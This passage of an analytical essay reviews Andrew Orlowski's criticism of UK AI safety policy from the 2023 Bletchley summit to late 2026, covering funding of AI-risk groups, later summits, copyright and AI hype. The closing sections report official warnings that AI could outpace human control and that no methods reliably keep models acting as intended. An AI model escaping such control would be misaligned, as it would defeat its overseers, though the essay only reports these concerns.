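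Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American doctors, who gave better advice with AI than without it but still scored below the leading models working alone. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5 to 13 per cent of chatbot answers to patients' questions unsafe. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of "physician-level" performance rest on narrow tests. Orlowski was right to worry about medical errors, but much less justified in treating the idea of AI doing some of a doctor's work as absurd.

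### TESCREAL and the $500 million

Orlowski called the people behind the fiction "weirdos" and borrowed a name for their beliefs. TESCREAL is an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping techno-utopian beliefs:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds;
- extropianism, an especially optimistic form of transhumanism;
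- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will cause a sudden break in history;
- cosmism, which looks to a human future in space;
- rationalism, here a community devoted to reasoning better;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

The label is useful for tracing friendships and shared ideas, but it covers people who want opposite policies. Orlowski acknowledged this, describing one camp that wants to speed AI up and another that fears it. He said they were united by their certainty that a "god-like AGI" would arrive sooner or later. But not everyone who worried was certain; Osborne, for example, had said only that it "might" happen this century.

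Orlowski thought these groups would have stayed obscure without Silicon Valley money, which gave them respectability through bodies such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom worked. He named two donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. He wrote that some $500 million of effective altruists' money had "lubricated" the policy obsession with AI, and credited the figure to the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

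Weiss-Blatt gives the $500 million figure in the Techdirt article *2023*, which is as hostile to the movement as Orlowski's. She used public grant records to add up what effective altruist organisations had given to work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. She left out grants for more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. The $500 million therefore covers a whole field over about nine years, or roughly $55 million a year. She did not say how much went on lobbying or how much reached Britain.

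Weiss-Blatt gave a more telling figure, which Orlowski did not use. By her count, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement and a partner of Sunak's taskforce. A government should take that funding into account when judging how many independent voices agree.

### Did AI crowd out the potholes?

Orlowski's complaint about potholes, hospitals and electricity needs evidence that the government's focus on AI displaced work on these problems. He could have shown, for example, that ministers put off NHS decisions to prepare for Bletchley, that the Treasury moved money from roads to AI safety, or that Parliament dropped a bill to make room for AI. He offered no such evidence and instead mentioned the problems alongside the summit, leaving readers to infer a connection.

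There is a little evidence of how much time ministers spent on the summit, though Orlowski did not cite it. Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Sunak and Donelan, the technology secretary, had given the summit "a massive amount of time". A prime minister who spends time with AI executives has less time for hospitals, but Mian did not say how many hours the summit took or name any work that it delayed.

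Mian said the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. This was a small sum by the standards of public spending, since the NHS in England spends £100 million in less than a day.

AI had not pushed other digital laws aside either. Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. But the King's Speech of 7 November left out the AI bill that the committee had asked for. Mian explained that ministers had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

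That hearing supported a better argument about neglect. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, pressed Mian on what he called "here-and-now risks". The government's standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year. Clark also asked whether the Electoral Commission had the power to stop deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still worried that regulators were under-resourced compared with the big developers, though it also praised the government as "active and forward-looking on AI".

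The government put new money into testing frontier models but left existing regulators to handle most present harms with the powers they already had. This is evidence of uneven attention, but weaker evidence that fear of extinction caused it, since ministers had already chosen to rely on existing regulators in March 2023, before Sunak took up the subject. The new institute did not ignore present harms. Clifford said it had shown the summit a model that gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class. Orlowski could not easily use this evidence, because he had dismissed worries about bias in June.

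### Who pays and who is right

Even a complete account of the funding would not settle whether AI is dangerous. People who take a foundation's grants can still be right, and Clegg, who thought AI was overhyped, worked for a company that was selling it. Someone's funding is a good reason to check their argument, but Orlowski did not do so.

People outside effective altruism shared the worry too. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, was working on neural networks decades before the movement existed. Sam Altman also signed it, and Orlowski himself had described Altman's return to OpenAI as the movement's defeat. Altman had commercial reasons to talk up his product, so his signature is weak evidence about the risk, but it does count against the idea that one subculture invented the fear and spread it to everyone else.

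There is also a case for preparing early. Cohen told MPs that nobody knew when superhuman AI would come, and that if it came soon and governments had not prepared, "we are out of luck." Milward, whom Orlowski had cited as baffled, offered a precedent for early preparation. In the 1980s the philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into human embryology, and its principles still worked for science that nobody had foreseen at the time.

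The precedent gives Orlowski a little support too. The first test-tube baby had already been born when Warnock began, so her committee was building rules around an existing technology. Her example therefore supports testing frontier AI, which also existed, more than it supports detailed plans for AGI. Preparation can become an excuse for putting off present problems. Osborne, who found the bleak scenario realistic, warned MPs against "bionic duckweed", the habit of leaving a problem alone because some future technology will solve it. He wanted people to deal with current problems now, and saw no conflict between that and preparing for worse ones.

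Orlowski's claim about conformity is the hardest to test. It rests on one unnamed "Whitehall insider", who told him that questioning how much progress AI had made would end a career in SW1, the postcode of Parliament and many ministries. The anonymity is understandable, since few officials would risk saying this under their own names if it were true. But Orlowski gave no example of anyone who had lost a job or a promotion. Outside the civil service, people expressed doubts freely. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Cohen directly that he was describing "an unrealistic scenario", and ten months later Metcalfe was still on the committee, questioning Clifford about the summit. However, MPs do not depend on Downing Street for committee seats as officials do for promotion, and the government had recruited its experts largely from the circles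 that worried most. Officials may well have felt the pressure that the insider described, but one anonymous remark is not enough to establish how many did.

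## November 2023 to December 2026: how the summit was judged and what Orlowski says now

The first reviews of Bletchley were more favourable than Orlowski's. Matthew Gill, who had called the summit a gamble beforehand, wrote for the Institute for Government a week after it that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". Gill thought the deal on testing, the new institute, the scientific report and the promise of more summits would have seemed, a fortnight earlier, at the upper end of what was plausible. But he doubted that Britain's influence would last, and thought other countries had humoured its hopes of leading the world as much as they had embraced them.

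Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the summit a very good idea and, on the whole, very well executed. He judged it by a low standard, because he thought the alternative was no summit at all. But he had seen what happened with the internet, whose designers never held a similar discussion about how people might abuse it.

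Martin also made the case about misdirected effort better than Orlowski would a month later, using a precedent that Orlowski's essay lacked. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments had prepared in good faith for a "Cyber 9/11". That threat turned out to be close to non-existent, and they had paid too little attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let attackers steal data and disrupt public services every day. He feared that hype about extinction would divert attention in the same way. Martin still thought that somebody should keep an eye on existential risk, and he wanted the makers of AI to be liable if their systems were not secure by design.

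### Critics who agreed with Orlowski, up to a point

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute made the criticism closest to Orlowski's, and made it earlier. In *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, published on 29 September, McBride (2023) complained that the summit was mainly about existential risk and that effective altruists had found strong support among Sunak and his advisers. He wrote that the idea that AI would end the world in the near future was "not grounded in reality". He also objected, as Orlowski did not, that the summit ignored existing international bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and that Britain was a minor player in a technology that American and Chinese firms dominated.

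McBride's forecast was half right. He expected no meaningful or long-lasting international commitments, and the Declaration was not binding. But he was too pessimistic in giving the summit little chance of influencing the wider discussion, because the institute, the scientific report and the series of summits all outlived Sunak's government.

Shazeda Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, an essay for the academic blog Crooked Timber, shared Orlowski's interest in who was paying. She and her colleagues at Princeton had been tracking the AI safety field since spring 2022. They described a tight network with its own web forums, careers advice, forecasters and research agenda, and prize competitions worth up to $1 million. People who joined the field without caring about effective altruism still had to go through institutions the movement had shaped. Ahmed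 worried that this would crowd out other views, and that known problems such as discriminatory hiring tools would seem less urgent.

That is a more careful account of influence than "hijack", though Ahmed also exaggerated when she wrote that the summit was looking hundreds of years ahead and was unconcerned with present harms. Participants spent much of their time on models due the following year, and one roundtable covered bias and inequality.

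Ahmed distrusted voluntary agreements and hoped for "more concrete regulation of AI", whereas Orlowski thought officials should have dismissed the scenario and got on with governing. Lazar and Nelson (2023), who were on Ahmed's side of the argument, had warned in July in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical safety agenda was inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical approach", one that studies the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Brian Chen (2023) criticised even the speech that US vice-president Kamala Harris gave during the summit. It covered threats to individuals and communities, but he objected that it still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Martin had thought Harris struck the balance better than Sunak did.

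Computer Weekly's *The great AI threat, or not* was closer to Orlowski in tone. It said criticising governments for discussing risks early was churlish, but called some of the debate "rather silly" because AI was just a technology and still had an off switch.

A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI praised Britain for holding the first summit and founding the institute, and went furthest by calling on the government to prohibit superintelligence. So both critics and admirers of the summit could want more regulation. Orlowski was unusual among the critics in wanting the government to do less.

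### What the summit left behind

The later summits moved away from Bletchley's focus on safety, so if effective altruists had captured the summits in 2023, their control did not last. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks from their models they would consider intolerable. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. India organised its AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, around people, planet and progress.

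The "State of the Science" report became the International AI Safety Report, still led by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first edition recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Orlowski's phrase "collaborative science fiction" fits poorly with a report that includes this disagreement.

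The AI Safety Institute also lasted, but in February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A columnist in *The Guardian* dismissed the change as a "virtue signal to Washington", where Donald Trump had just returned to power. But it moved the institute towards crime and national security, and away from a subject Orlowski had mocked in 2023. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* investigation, that people in the field still regarded the institute as a global leader.

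Will Dunn's account complicates Orlowski's picture of a frightened elite. Dunn thought Sunak had no choice but to offer Britain as a convener, because the country had no foundation models of its own and had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014. The mood in Whitehall changed after Labour won the 2024 election, and for about two years ministers were hardly panicking about AI, though they may have been credulous. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had briefed Sunak on whether AI was an existential threat, presented AI to Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 as a way to fix the state. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Dunn worried that ministers were handing power to foreign companies out of enthusiasm.

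Fear of AI also led to little legislation. Sunak left office in July 2024 without legislating on frontier AI. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, yet it was a backbench Labour MP, Alex Sobel, who introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, according to UnHerd (2026), called for controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent systems.

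### Copyright

Orlowski's 2023 warning about copyright has held up better than most of what he wrote that year. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee sided with creators, saying it did not believe it was fair for technology firms to use rights holders' data commercially without permission or payment (quoted in Willison, 2024). Labour then proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

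In *AI is about to pull off the heist of the century*, Orlowski (2025) compared this to making householders post a "Do Not Steal" sign and then do the police work themselves. He argued that AI companies pay for computers and staff but wanted the material they train on for free. He also attacked the claim that copyright would hold back science, pointing out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a database of proteins, not from Beach Boys songs. This is a good argument about songs, but it is weaker for textbooks and journals, which a general-purpose model could well need to help a scientist.

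He was wrong that no other country had proposed "such a radical step". The European Union's 2019 copyright directive already let companies mine published work unless its owner opted out, and Japan's law was even looser. The Conservatives' abandoned 2022 plan had offered no opt-out.

Orlowski was right about the opposition. British newspapers ran matching front covers under the slogan "Make it Fair". Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* described the covers but argued that licensing was no answer either. Only about 3 per cent of respondents to the government's online consultation chose the opt-out plan.

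The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 required ministers to report on the matter but did not settle it. That November the High Court largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the AI company Stability AI, holding that a model which does not store copies of the pictures it learned from is not itself an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its complaint about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, so the court did not rule on the main question. In March 2026 ministers reported that they no longer had a preferred option. Neither the heist that Orlowski predicted nor a duty to pay had become law.

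### The bubble and the machines

Orlowski became more dismissive of AI itself. His columns for spiked in these years include *Why 'artificial intelligence' keeps getting dumber* and *Grok's Hitler hallucinations expose the stupidity of AI*. In *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, published on 2 January, Orlowski (2026) wrote that the bubble would "almost certainly burst" that year. He made the same case in February on The Sceptic podcast, in the episode *Bursting the AI Bubble* (2026).

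Unlike his 2023 essay, Orlowski's January column lists practical failures of AI in British public life. West Midlands Police had used AI to prepare a report that justified banning the Israeli fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, and the report cited trouble at a game that never took place. The chief constable confirmed later that month that the nonexistent game came from Microsoft's Copilot. Orlowski also pointed to invented quotations in a Scottish employment tribunal's judgment, which he suspected an AI had written. These cases are about officials trusting a chatbot too much, a problem that a government concerned with present harms could address.

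His statistics were less careful. He cited IBM for the claim that three out of four AI projects had failed. The 2,000 chief executives IBM surveyed had said that a quarter of projects delivered the return they expected, but a project can fall short of that without failing. He also cited a Carnegie Mellon University finding that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks. That figure was fair for early 2025, but he called the study a survey when it was an experiment in a simulated company.

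By the autumn of 2026 the AI companies were using agents heavily. That September, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a letter from the AI Security Institute to the prime minister. OpenAI has a commercial reason to value its own product highly, and heavy use does not show how often the agents succeed. Still, it would be odd for a company to use a product this much if it were simply "dysfunctional", as Orlowski had called ChatGPT in 2023.

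Dunn reported that Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues had tested chatbots in conversations with nearly 80,000 people in Britain and found them very persuasive and becoming more so. The chatbots were persuasive even though they also made things up, which had been Orlowski's complaint about them since 2022.

On the separate question of whether people can control a capable model, the institute's directors wrote in the same letter that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This admission concerns the state of the science and does not describe anything a model has done.

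A model that sometimes departs from its developers' intentions is also a long way from one that seeks power for itself. Extinction would require much more to go wrong, including a system that people couldn't stop once they noticed the problem. This evidence doesn't show how likely that is, but it does undermine Orlowski's reason for dismissing the question, which was that LLMs were too feeble to be worth planning for.

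His forecast of a crash is a separate matter. Investors can pay too much for a technology that works, and many did with railways.

### Burnham's tipping point

Orlowski returned to his 2023 essay in *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI*, published in spiked on 3 December 2026. Three days earlier, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had talked about AI to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. "NPC" stands for "non-player character", a figure in a video game who follows a script. Orlowski retold the story of the MP and the cows, quoted his own line about science fiction, and wrote that the fiction had now become "the UK's default policy position on AI". He thought panic was being treated as the only acceptable opinion.

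Burnham's subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The day before, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's directors, had sent him their letter discussing it. He read parts of the letter to the committee, according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne posted that evening in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors said that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up their work. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no reliable proof that present safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global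 action* (2026).

Burnham's language falls a little short of panic. He told the MPs that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom", and went on to talk about health research and productivity. In his starker written statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He mentioned extinction on neither occasion. Orlowski took that part of his case from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whom he quoted as "incredibly worried" that AI could lead to extinction.

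Orlowski picked up on the phrase "tipping point". He wrote that climate campaigners such as Extinction Rebellion were fond of it and used it to justify emergency action that bypasses normal debate and puts policy into law without proper scrutiny. He expected AI "doomers" to do the same. The comparison is a fair warning about rhetoric, because a deadline that nobody can date is a convenient way to end an argument. But it doesn't show that the deadline is false, since one campaign can be right and another wrong even if both use the same metaphor. Whether AI research is speeding itself up has to be measured.

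Burnham did not bypass anyone that week either. He made his case to a parliamentary committee when answering a question from Byrne, who told him that his principles echoed a report MPs had published two weeks earlier. Burnham published the institute's letter the same afternoon. His announcement included only one bill, on cyber security, which Parliament had yet to pass.

Orlowski's other charge, that global guardrails flatter politicians, was better supported. He compared Burnham's plan to the UN climate conferences and their "globe-trotting" officials, and called British leadership in regulation "the ultimate soft-power exercise" for a post-imperial class. The phrase Orlowski quoted, "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", is in the transcript. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's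 presidency in 2027. But Burnham also told the committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here", and he borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump.

Even if Burnham was vain, his plan could still be sensible, and it was more definite than the one Orlowski had mocked in June 2023, when nobody could say what a London watchdog would inspect. Burnham's plan had four principles: people should be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in; developers should report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

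The plan had no means of making a company comply. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would follow the principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. Orlowski had complained in 2023 about wolves agreeing to regulate the sheep. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and de Zoete, according to Dunn, had once worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman.

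Orlowski also complained that Burnham had spent about 20 minutes on AI and had "said nothing on welfare, defence or geopolitics". But Burnham had begun the session by discussing a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The attack was still under investigation, but Downing Street said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In 2023 Orlowski had contrasted neglected hospitals with imagined AI threats, but by the end of 2026 ministers were funding the protection of hospitals from AI that already existed. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against AI-assisted attacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.
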